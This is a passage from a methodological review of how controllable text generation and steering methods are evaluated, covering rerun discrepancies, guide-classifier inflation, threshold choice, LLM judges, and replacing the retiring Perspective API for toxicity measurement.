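GeDi ranks first according to two classifiers and fourth according to the third. More seeds would not have resolved this disagreement, because GeDi's score from any one classifier varied by only about a point across seeds and prompt sets. Averaging the classifiers' scores puts Prior CTG first and GeDi third, but a majority vote puts GeDi first with 97.4%. Lorandi and Belz preferred the average because DeBERTa agreed least with the other two classifiers and would often be outvoted. That is reasonable, but researchers should choose how to combine classifiers before they see the scores, because the choice determines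 which method ranks first.

For texts that had to meet a sentiment target and a topic target at once, Lorandi and Belz counted only those that met both. Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic in 64.9%. The average of the two is 75.2%, the figure that earlier papers would have reported, but only 53.9% of its texts met both targets. PPLM came close behind at 51.9%. (The paper's discussion puts PPLM first, which contradicts its own table.)

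Lorandi and Belz's test was not equally fair to all systems. They used the settings from each system's original paper, so the limit on text length varied from 20 tokens for DExperts and DisCup to 100 for GeDi and 256 for CTRL. They also scored the text from six systems exactly as the code returned it, which is fair only if all six programs treat the prompt in the same way.

PPLM and CAT-PAW had an equivalent for only one of the four target topics, science and technology, and systems generally did best on that topic. If the topic averages for PPLM and CAT-PAW cover only science and technology, they are not comparable with those for GeDi and Prior CTG, which handled all four topics.

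Poor examples may have lowered the chat models' scores. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced Llama 2's sentiment score from 90.7% to 82.1% and Falcon's from 79.8% to 65.8%. Lorandi and Belz conclude that examples do not help. But for the neutral prompts and PPLM openings, the "positive" example was a factual sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior, and the "negative" one gave the size of a test object for a spacecraft sail. Neither expresses much sentiment, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of well-chosen examples.

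The 12 systems date from 2019 to 2023, so their ranking is out of date. Lorandi and Belz found that specialised systems beat prompting, but they tested prompting on two chat models from 2023, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* suggests the opposite for newer activation steering methods. Lorandi and Belz's study is now more useful for checking how well the evaluation methods work.

### When a rerun scores at chance

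Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the original papers. Five of theirs were lower and three higher, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.31. They conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

| Attribute | System | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Prior CTG | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Sentiment | CAT-PAW | 52.1 | 65.2 |
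| Sentiment | BOLT | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| Sentiment | PPLM | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Sentiment | DExperts | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| Sentiment | DisCup | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Topic | Prior CTG | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| Topic | CAT-PAW | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Eight pairs are very few for a correlation, and one of them, DExperts, is responsible for most of the reduction in it. Without that pair, the correlation rises to about 0.74, and among the remaining seven pairs, four scores are lower and three are higher.

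The DExperts result is suspicious because half the targets were positive and half negative, so a system that ignored the target would score about 50%. Such a score could mean that the original result was badly inflated or that the rerun never applied the steering.

The evidence strongly suggests that the rerun failed. Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists the DExperts strength as α = 0.0, which turns steering off, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive targets and −3.2 for negative ones. The rerun's result is also almost identical to the 50.0% positive that unsteered GPT-2 scored on the same prompts in the original paper. Human ratings also suggest that the original steering worked. When Liu and colleagues steered positive prompts toward negative text, raters preferred DExperts to unsteered GPT-2 and three other methods in 62% to 78% of comparisons.

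The listed value could still be a typo in the appendix, but the outputs Lorandi and Belz published allow a quick check. At α = 0 the target has no influence, so the "positive" and "negative" runs should produce identical text when the seed and prompt are the same. A fuller check would run DExperts at α = 0 and ±3.2 on the same prompts and score both sets of outputs with the same three classifiers. If the score rises from 50% to around 95%, the rerun was at fault. If it stays near 50% at ±3.2, that would cast doubt on the original claim. Scoring the original outputs, which are also public, with the three classifiers would show how much of the 95.4% depended on Liu and colleagues' choice of classifier.

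A second system, Multi CTG, has the same symptom. It steers sentiment and topic together, and it scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on topic and 12.5% on both. With two sentiments and four topics, chance gives 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Either the steering was not applied to the model, or the scoring matched texts with the wrong targets. Reading a few texts for each target would probably show which. The study does not report an unsteered baseline for every system. Such baselines would have exposed both cases, because the scores would have been the same with and without steering.

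### Rerunning the original code

In an earlier study, *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, the same researchers, Lorandi and Belz (2024), reran Multi CTG and three versions of Prior CTG with the original code and trained models. Each system wrote five continuations of each of the 35 PPLM openings for every target. Multi CTG scored 84.9% on sentiment and 84.5% on topic, close to the published 86.7% and 84.8%. New prompts and classifiers could explain some of the later fall to 50.1% and 24.9%, but they are unlikely to explain why those scores are so close to chance.

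Prior CTG's sentiment score on the PPLM openings fell from 99.7% in the original paper to 91.6% in the comparative study. Lorandi and Belz had obtained 99.3% in their earlier rerun with the original code and classifier, so the published score was repeatable. The drop must come from something that changed in the comparative study, such as the classifiers or the settings.

All 31 rankings that Lorandi and Belz checked matched those in the original papers. But the rankings come from only four pairs of systems, compared on many measures, so they are weaker evidence than 31 independent comparisons would be. All the systems came from one research group, and Lorandi and Belz did not rerun the older methods that the group had used for comparison. A rerun with the same classifier also repeats that classifier's mistakes, so getting the same number again does not show that the number is right.

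The rerun uncovered one reporting error. The original paper named Perspective API as its toxicity classifier, but the published script used a DeBERTa model trained on a public set of toxic comments. Lorandi and Belz tried both and found that DeBERTa's scores were closer to the published ones, which therefore probably came from DeBERTa. Even so, the non-toxic rates rose by 4 to 6 points in the rerun, while sentiment and topic moved by less than 2. A reader who trusted the paper's description would have compared the published rates with Perspective scores from other studies, unaware that they came from a different classifier.

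## Choosing a classifier independent of the steering method

The choice of classifier matters most when the steering method itself uses a classifier for guidance. A score from that same classifier partly measures how well the method exploits the classifier's mistakes.

### Why a guiding classifier overstates success

In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the classifier labelled 48 texts positive, 36 of them correctly and 12 by mistake. Suppose a steering method keeps only the texts that this classifier labels positive. If the same classifier then scores those 48 texts, the measured success rate is 100%, but the true rate is 75% because the method kept the 12 mislabelled texts.

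A second classifier with the same error rates gives a much more accurate measurement if its mistakes fall on different texts. It would label about 90% of the 36 positive texts and 20% of the other 12 as positive, for a measured rate of 73%. If it repeated half of the first classifier's 12 false alarms, the rate would be 80%, and if it repeated all of them, 93%. An external classifier is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the classifier that guides the steering.

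*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) reported both kinds of score. Its method starts with a prompt followed by blanks and repeatedly proposes a new token for one position. It accepts or rejects each proposal based on how fluent the text is and how strongly a sentiment classifier favours the target. The paper compared this method with PPLM on continuations of 14 prompts, with equal numbers of positive and negative targets, so chance is 50%.

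| Length in tokens | Mix and Match, by its guide | Mix and Match, by external classifier | PPLM, by Mix and Match's guide | PPLM, by external classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

Mix and Match scores 25 to 30 points lower on the external classifier than on the classifier that guided it. Guidance can't explain the whole drop, because PPLM also drops 13 to 17 points and neither classifier guided it. Subtracting PPLM's drop gives a rough estimate that Mix and Match gained 12 to 16 points from being scored by the classifier that guided it. Mix and Match beats PPLM on both classifiers, but its lead shrinks from more than 20 points to about 8 on the external one.

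The problem is even clearer in another of their experiments, where the task was to rewrite sentences so that a character seemed more active or more passive. The researchers could steer with either a trained classifier or a list of verbs. Steering with the classifier scored 96.5% on the classifier and 69.0% on the verb list. Steering with the list scored 23.1% on the classifier and 86.0% on the list. Using both together scored about 90% on each, but left neither as an independent check.

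### Two diffusion papers with the same guide

FK steering, a method for diffusion language models, develops several texts in parallel. At regular intervals it estimates how each unfinished text will score on a guiding classifier, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Its aim is to sample from a reweighted version of the model's distribution:

new P(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(λ · r(x))

Here r(x) is the guide's reward for text x, and λ is the steering strength. The formula boosts a harmless text with a mistakenly high reward as much as a toxic text with the same reward.

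Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) steered two models toward toxicity in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. They scored the resulting texts with both the classifier that guided the steering and a held-out classifier. The table shows the share of texts each classifier labelled toxic.

| Model and method | Guide | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
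| MDLM, unsteered | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MDLM, best of 8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| MDLM, FK steering with 4 parallel texts | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| MDLM, FK steering with 8 | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| MDLM, FK steering with 8 and better reward estimates | 64.7% | 51.7% |
| SSD-LM, unsteered | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| SSD-LM, FK steering with 8 | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| SSD-LM, FK steering with 8 and learned rewards | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| SSD-LM, FK steering with 4 and gradients from learned rewards | 55.6% | 56.3% |

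The held-out classifier's scores also show that the steering works. They are higher than the guide's when steering is weak, but on MDLM the order reverses as steering gets stronger. The last improvement raises the guide's score by 11.3 points but the held-out classifier's by only 3.4. With 300 texts in each of three runs, the 3.4-point gain could be due to chance.

On SSD-LM, the two classifiers' scores stay close even above 55%, so a high guide score alone does not prove that a method has exploited its guide. MDLM may differ from SSD-LM because its text is much less fluent, which may make both classifiers less reliable.

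*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang et al., 2025) used the same toxicity classifier to guide generation. Its method, particle Gibbs sampling, repeats a similar process several times and carries the whole generation history of one good text into the next round. On MDLM, it reached up to 99.7% for toxicity and 100% for positive sentiment. But these scores came from the classifiers that guided generation, and the paper reports no held-out classifier for either attribute.

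These figures are hard to interpret because picking the best of 64 unsteered MDLM texts already scored 99.6% on sentiment, again as measured by the guide. Dang and colleagues conclude that the control tasks leave little room for improvement. That is true when the guide is used for scoring, but FK steering's held-out score of 51.7% shows that there might be plenty of room when a different classifier is used.

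The mathematics experiment has a better design. A reward model guides the search, but success means answering the problem correctly, which the best version did 94.5% of the time. Sentiment and toxicity have no answer key, so a second judge has to score the outputs.

### Degrees of independence

An external classifier can still be a near copy of the guide, so how much evidence its score adds depends on what the two have in common.

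| What differs from the guide | Example | Errors they can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weights | Two BERT models that both learned from Yelp reviews | Habits of review language, such as treating every "not" as a complaint |
| Training data | One model learned from film reviews, the other from tweets | A forced choice between positive and negative |
| Label definition | One model counts all profanity, the other only attacks on a person | Trouble with sarcasm or quotation |
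| Kind of judge | A trained classifier and a human reader | Cases where the text itself is ambiguous |

The two sentiment classifiers in *Mix and Match* belong in the top row. Both are BERT models trained on Yelp reviews. If "family-friendly" appears mostly in favourable reviews, each model may learn to treat it as positive, even in a neutral description of a cinema. Training the second model separately does not prevent this, because the association is in the data. The external scores of 65% to 69% may therefore still be too high.

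FK steering's two toxicity classifiers differ more, but some of their training data comes from the same source. The guide, s-nlp's *Toxicity Classification Model*, is a RoBERTa model trained on about 2 million examples from three datasets by Jigsaw, a Google unit that ran public competitions on detecting toxic comments. The held-out model comes from TextDetox, a 2024 research competition on rewriting toxic text. It is a multilingual version of RoBERTa trained on examples in nine languages, but its 5,000 English examples also come partly from Jigsaw. If Jigsaw's annotators tended to mark harmless swearing as toxic, both models could have learned to do the same. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a classifier trained on examples that different annotators labelled under different instructions.

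A classifier with a different label definition is more independent, but it makes differences between scores harder to interpret. If a method scores 60% on a profanity classifier and 20% on a classifier for personal attacks, the method may have exploited the first classifier, or it may have produced a lot of profanity that attacks no one. Researchers should first find classifiers whose definitions match the attribute they want, then choose an independent one from among them.

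### Domain shift

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy on texts similar to its training data. Steered continuations are often shorter, stranger and about other subjects, and this difference, called domain shift, can change the classifier's error rates.

The two Yelp classifiers show how large the effect can be. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran both on review sentences that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. One classified 83.7% of them as matching the target, and the other 85.6%. But on PPLM's continuations of general prompts, the two classifiers differed by 13 to 17 points. One of *Mix and Match*'s samples for negative sentiment reads "the lake was not supposed to be navigable under any circumstances". A classifier trained only on reviews has little basis for judging whether that is a complaint or a plain fact.

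The result was more extreme in their formality test, where an external classifier labelled 100% of the human-written informal sentences informal but only 9.4% of the human-written formal sentences formal. *Mix and Match* scored 23.1% when aiming for formal text, higher than the human-written formal sentences. The human result makes it more likely that the classifier labelled almost everything in this dataset informal. The researchers instead attribute low scores for formal text to the difficulty of writing formally.

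Researchers can catch such failures before the experiment starts by running the classifier on texts of known type that resemble the planned outputs in length, subject and formatting. If it misclassifies clear human-written examples, its score for a steering method is weak evidence of the method's effect. Even if it passes, researchers still need human labels on a sample of the outputs to establish its error rates on machine-written text.

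### Choosing a threshold

Benchmark figures can also mislead researchers about where to set the threshold. s-nlp reports an AUC of 0.98 for its toxicity model, which means that a random toxic comment outscores a random non-toxic one 98% of the time. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate at one threshold, is 0.76. The model ranks comments well but still makes many errors when a threshold turns that ranking into labels.

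The held-out model's F1 of 0.965, which TextDetox reports for English, looks much better, but half of its test set was toxic, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Suppose a classifier detects 96.5% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 3.5% of the others. Its F1 is 0.965 if half the texts are toxic and about 0.85 if a tenth are, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the texts it flags.

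The mix of training examples also affects what a score of 0.5 means. A classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts tends to score too high where toxicity is less common. Multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p), by the ratio of toxic to non-toxic texts in the new setting corrects for this. If a tenth of texts are toxic, that ratio is 1/9, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and only scores above 0.9 stay above 0.5. This may be why the held-out classifier labelled 1.9% of MDLM's unsteered texts toxic while the guide labelled 0.3%.

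One tempting rule is to choose the threshold at which false alarms and misses cancel out. They cancel at only one true success rate. Take a threshold with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%:

| True success rate | Misses per 100 texts | False alarms per 100 texts | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 9 | 17.5% |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 12 | 2 | 70% |

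A method that raises the true rate from 10% to 80% gains 70 points, but the classifier shows a gain of 52.5. As long as the error rates stay constant:

measured change = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true change

For comparing methods, it is better to pick the threshold with the largest difference between the two rates, because it shrinks real differences between methods the least. Researchers can estimate both rates at several thresholds on a small pilot set of human-labelled texts. The pilot set should include some steered texts from separate prompts, because unsteered texts may contain too few examples of the attribute.

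Researchers should then fix the threshold before looking at the steered test outputs. Someone who has seen the scores can place the threshold just below a cluster of the new method's texts and just above a rival's. Trying several thresholds and reporting the best also inflates the result, as it does with steering strengths. An and colleagues wrote their politeness thresholds into the instructions for their LLM judge. The judge rates each request from −2 to +2, and a text counts as polite at +0.75 or above and as impolite below −0.75. Moving those thresholds afterwards would change how many texts count as neutral, and therefore every method's success rate.

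### Averages, votes and text infilling

Averaging several classifiers reduces the effect of disagreements such as the one over GeDi, but it does not reduce an error that they all share. If three classifiers all had the error rates of the earlier example (a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%), each would measure 48% when the true rate is 40%, and so their average would also be 48%.

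A majority vote can do better, because at least two classifiers must make the same mistake to produce a false positive. If the three classifiers err independently, the vote's false positive rate falls to 10.4%, its true positive rate rises to 97.2%, and the measured success rate is 45%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote also gives 48%. Classifiers trained on the same reviews will be closer to the second case. Reporting each classifier's score beside the combined one shows readers how much the classifiers disagree.

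CTRLEval, a metric from 2022, doesn't train a classifier on labelled examples. It uses text infilling, adding a phrase such as "It was ___" to the output and comparing the probabilities that a pretrained language model gives to words such as "good" and "bad" in the blank. It then combines the results from several phrasings. The steering method and the metric therefore can't share errors learned from the same labelled reviews. But the score depends on the choice of phrases and words, and comparing only "good" with "bad" leaves no neutral option for a bland text, as with a two-way sentiment classifier. CTRLEval is more useful as a secondary check than as the main score.

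### LLM judges and what their agreement proves

Unlike the usual sentiment classifier, an LLM judge can follow a written definition and can answer "neither". It also does not have to share training data with a classifier used to guide the steering. But its labels depend on its instructions, which can favour a steering method even if that method never used the judge.

For example, in the politeness test by An and colleagues, the steering method favours tokens such as "Thanks", "please" and "Hi" for polite text, and the judge's instructions list gratitude, "please" and greetings as signs of politeness. The judge may therefore rate a request as polite because it contains words the method inserted, even when the request as a whole does not sound polite.

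The researchers checked their reading-level judge, GPT-4o, more thoroughly by comparing it with a second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The texts matched the intended level 84.5% of the time according to GPT-4o and 85.2% according to Gemini, and the two gave the same label to 83.3% of texts. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o alone.

Agreement between the two judges does not show that their labels are right. If the judges departed from the intended level independently, they would agree on about 73% of texts. The agreement beyond that could come from texts that missed their intended level and that both judges labeled correctly, or from texts that both mislabeled in the same way.

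Both judges also followed the same instructions, which require them to choose the lower reading level when the text is too corrupted to judge reliably. This rule is questionable because a method that aims for elementary text can get credit for producing garbled sentences. The judges can agree in these cases and both be wrong, because they apply the same rule.

Three human annotators' ratings matched the intended level less often than GPT-4o's did, at 78% for elementary texts, 63% for intermediate ones, 73% for advanced ones and 71% overall. The percentages imply that each annotator rated only 17 texts per level, or 51 in all. The margin of error is therefore about 12 points, so the true gap between the annotators and GPT-4o could be very small or more than 20 points. The human ratings still confirm that the steering had an effect, since chance would give 33%.

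The annotators were graduate students with good English, and they used the same definitions as the LLM judges. Their ratings test whether people who apply those definitions reach similar labels. To find out whether the elementary texts are easier to read, the researchers would have to test how well learners of English understand them.

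## Measuring toxicity as Perspective API closes

Many toxicity results in steering research come from one external classifier, Perspective API, which its owner, Jigsaw, is shutting down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. Researchers now need a new classifier, and anyone who wants to compare new results with old ones also needs a way to relate the two sets of scores.

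### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. A user sends a short text, and the program returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and separate scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

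The service was free and fast, and it eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. A Jigsaw engineering manager told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the service to evaluate their models' outputs and to remove harmful text from training data.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. After Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts on Perspective and HELM adopted Perspective too, researchers needed its scores to compare new results with earlier ones, so they kept using it whether or not it was the most accurate tool. As late as January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* cited Perspective's "established credibility" as a reason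 for choosing it.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw's definition assumes that toxic comments drive people away, which is often untrue. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also cite a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger reply trees than others. Some readers may still leave while others stay to argue, but a score based on the text alone can't capture an effect that depends on the reader. The definition fits steered text even less well, because a continuation of the prompt "The potato" is not part of a discussion that someone could leave.

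Perspective's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions for the people who labelled its training data let them mark a comment as toxic if either was true. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses similar wording in its own rating task, which describes a very toxic comment as hateful, aggressive, disrespectful "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave". If 10 of 100 comments are rude, 8 are likely to drive people away, and 6 are both, then 6 are toxic under the public definition and 12 under the annotation rule.

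Perspective also scores each text without its context. "You're dead" gets the same score in a threat as in a joke between friends playing a video game. In steering tests, researchers often remove the prompt before scoring, which removes the little context it provided. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 125 tokens. A 20-token continuation fits easily, but an insult near the end of a 256-token text would not affect the score.

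Perspective scores are hard to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues reject the documentation's claim that a score is the share of people who would find a comment toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores to a set of texts of which half were toxic. If the scores are accurate probabilities for that mix, the odds correction from the previous section gives a text scoring 0.8 a 17% chance of being toxic when only 5% of texts are toxic. The usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore a convention and has no special meaning for steered text.

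Some of Perspective's errors are systematic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective too often flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. It also misses implicit hate, which relies on hints and background knowledge instead of offensive words. When the goal is to elicit toxicity, a method that makes a model repeat slurs will therefore score better than one that makes it write sly contempt. When the goal is to suppress toxicity, a model could appear to improve by switching from open abuse to polite contempt.

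Some of the criticism is weaker than the rest. Perspective reached an F1 of at most 0.33 on tweets from members of the US Congress, but the human coders were judging political incivility, which Perspective was not built to detect. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published enough about the tool for outsiders to find its faults, while its closed competitors did not. The long list of known faults therefore doesn't show that Perspective was worse than those competitors. On real-world hate speech, Perspective did very poorly, but still better than academic models.

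### How detoxification hurt minority dialects

Biased toxicity labels do more damage when a steering method learns from them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested four methods of steering GPT-2 away from toxicity, including PPLM and GeDi. All four learned from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, a large set of news-site comments with human toxicity labels. The paper then measured how well the steered models predicted non-toxic tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English, the paper's term for the comparison dialect, and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities.

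Stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With strong GeDi steering, it was almost 400 times as high. That ratio probably reflects a few dialect words to which GeDi gave almost no probability, so human judgements are more informative. Crowdworkers compared steered continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with continuations from unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

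Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels, so it may not be limited to old models like GPT-2. Annotators who did not know the dialect often mistook it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. If an external classifier trained on similar labels were used to measure toxicity, the disappearance of the dialect would look like a success.

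### When one tool filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues call this problem circular evaluation. Developers used Perspective to remove flagged text from training data, and the models trained on the remaining text were then scored with Perspective.

A hypothetical model writes 1,000 texts, of which 40 are hostile, 60 are harmless but in a minority dialect, and 900 are harmless and in standard English. A classifier flags 36 of the hostile texts and, by mistake, 30 of the dialect texts, so measured toxicity is 6.6%. The developer then uses the same classifier to filter the training data and retrains the model. The new model writes just as many hostile texts but no longer writes in the dialect, so measured toxicity falls to 3.6%.

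Liu and colleagues trained the toxicity experts in DExperts, a steering method, on comments that people had labelled for a Jigsaw competition. Hartmann and colleagues incorrectly describe the method as trained on Perspective's labels. Using the human labels makes evaluation with Perspective less circular, but the method and its grader still share a labelling scheme. An independent test needs a classifier that played no part in filtering the data, training the method or guiding the output.

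### The same text with different scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers and did not announce every change. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in early 2023 by sending old texts through the service again.

| What they rescored | Earlier score | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of those and all other prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
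| Toxic fraction of OpenAI's text-curie-001 in HELM | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA | 33.2% | 23.6% |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. The paper reports 49%, which does not match its own counts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Rescoring changed the toxic fractions of 13 of the 37 models in HELM, which caused 24 changes of rank. The model text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Such jumps in rank exaggerate the changes in measured toxicity because the models were so close together. After rescoring, the models in places 17 to 34 all had toxic fractions between 8.3% and 10.1%. With five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for each model is at least 0.8 points, so many of those ranks were uncertain before Jigsaw's changes.

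The result for UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, is more serious. The UDDIA paper compared its recent scores with scores copied from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the older methods than it had in the published comparison. A new method can seem to beat older ones partly because the classifier now gives the same text lower toxicity scores.

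Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they keep the prompt labels from 2020, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of Perspective scores as non-toxic, which makes the models look less toxic than they would with updated labels.

### Choosing a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. Each kind of replacement for Perspective API solves a different part of this problem.

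**Open classifiers** are models that anyone can download. The file does not change, so researchers can repeat a measurement years later. Two common ones are Detoxify and the RoBERTa model of Logacheva and colleagues, the s-nlp model that guided FK steering in the previous section. Both were trained on Jigsaw's data, so they probably share some of Perspective's biases. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent.

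Open classifiers can also give very different scores to the same steered text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, added a toxicity vector to the activations of a small Llama model while it summarised news articles. At a steering strength of 2, one classifier gave the summaries an average toxicity of 0.27 and the other gave them 0.04. The paper's main table reports 0.10, the average of those two scores and a severe-toxicity score of 0.00. The text was already breaking down at that strength, and classifiers trained on ordinary comments may handle such text poorly. Braun and colleagues checked several of their other automatic scores against an LLM judge, but not the toxicity scores, so it is unclear which classifier was more accurate.

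**Safety classifiers** such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are also downloadable, and they accept a written policy, so researchers can supply their own definition of toxicity. The results then depend on the policy's wording, so the paper has to publish it. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the model under its "latest" label can change, so it could cause the same problem as Perspective.

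Many safety classifiers measure something other than toxicity. Polite instructions for building a weapon are unsafe but not toxic, and a crude insult can be toxic without helping anyone do harm. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer et al., 2026) ran four classifiers on the same model responses and found very little agreement. This is unsurprising because the four came from benchmarks for toxicity, implicit hate, attacks on a model's safeguards, and refusals. Researchers therefore cannot replace Perspective with just any safety classifier.

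**LLM judges** have the best recent results. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, given a written definition, agreed with human labels on 766 online posts more closely than the other detectors did. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. The study used the same posts to choose the best detector, so this figure may be slightly too high.

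*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had 15 people rate the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7. The average ratings from LLM judges were off by 0.16 points, while Perspective's and Detoxify's were too low by 0.82 and 1.03. This comparison is unfair to the classifiers because it converts the probability that a sentence is toxic into a rating of how toxic it is. A mildly rude sentence that people rate 3 may rightly get a probability near 0, which converts to a rating near 1. A better test for steering research would be how well each tool separates toxic from non-toxic sentences.

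The judge's design also matters. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12. The choice of model mattered most. Papers therefore need to report the model version, the full prompt and the scale.

A classifier that agrees with people can still have a bias that distorts steering results. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested seven LLMs on news comments that crowd raters had labelled. Among the non-toxic comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. Raising the threshold did not remove the bias. Even when each LLM flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, it flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three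 times as often as those with none.

Steering toward insults may well make a model address the reader more often. If steering only raised the number of second-person words from none to four or more, Haiku's measured toxicity could rise by about 39 points even if none of the texts were toxic. Haiku did not show this bias on chatbot dialogues, so it may not affect every kind of steered text. Researchers can test for it by comparing the judge's false positive rates on harmless outputs with and without "you".

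A sensible replacement for Perspective is an open classifier as the main score, an LLM judge given a written definition of toxicity as a second score, and human labels for a sample of the outputs. The judge should preferably be an open model too, since a company can withdraw a closed one, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective.

### Linking old and new results

A score from a new classifier is not comparable with a published Perspective score. Researchers who have the old outputs can avoid the problem by scoring everything again:

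1. Collect the saved outputs of the older methods. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, the data release from Pozzobon and colleagues, includes files for HELM, DExperts and UDDIA.
2. Score the old and new outputs with the same version of the new classifier and the same threshold. If the results depend on whether the prompt was toxic, score the prompts again too.
3. Compare the methods using only these new scores.
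4. Until 31 December, anyone who still has access can also score all the texts with Perspective and save the results with the date.
5. Publish the texts, scores, classifier version and exact threshold rule. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while its code does not.

Sometimes the old outputs are lost and only a published toxic fraction remains. A rough conversion is possible if both classifiers have scored some other set of similar texts:

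new rate ≈ a × old rate + b × (1 − old rate)

Here a is the share of texts the old classifier flags that the new one also flags, and b is the share of texts the old classifier doesn't flag that the new one does. With a = 70% and b = 2%, an old rate of 10% becomes 8.8%, and one of 40% becomes 29.2%.

These shares vary with the texts. Where toxicity is common, a larger share of the old classifier's flags are correct, so the new classifier will usually confirm more of them, which raises a. Methods can also respond differently to a change of classifier, as UDDIA did. Before relying on the formula, researchers should test it by predicting the new rates of methods whose outputs they still have. If the prediction errors are larger than the differences between the methods, the old figure can't be used in the comparison. The formula does not work for expected maximum toxicity or toxicity probability,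 which depend on how the scores are spread across each prompt's continuations.

For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a fixed control set that the maintainers rescore each time. If its scores change, they should rescore every model. A control set is still useful with LLM judges, whose labels can vary between runs. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku on the same comments in a later batch, 2.4% of its labels changed.

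Hartmann and colleagues have also released an archive of Perspective scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It covers RealToxicityPrompts and data from some steering papers, including *Mix and Match*. For each text it gives six scores, the query time and an identifier, but not the text itself. To get the text, researchers have to download the original dataset and match the identifiers, which will fail for posts that are no longer available.

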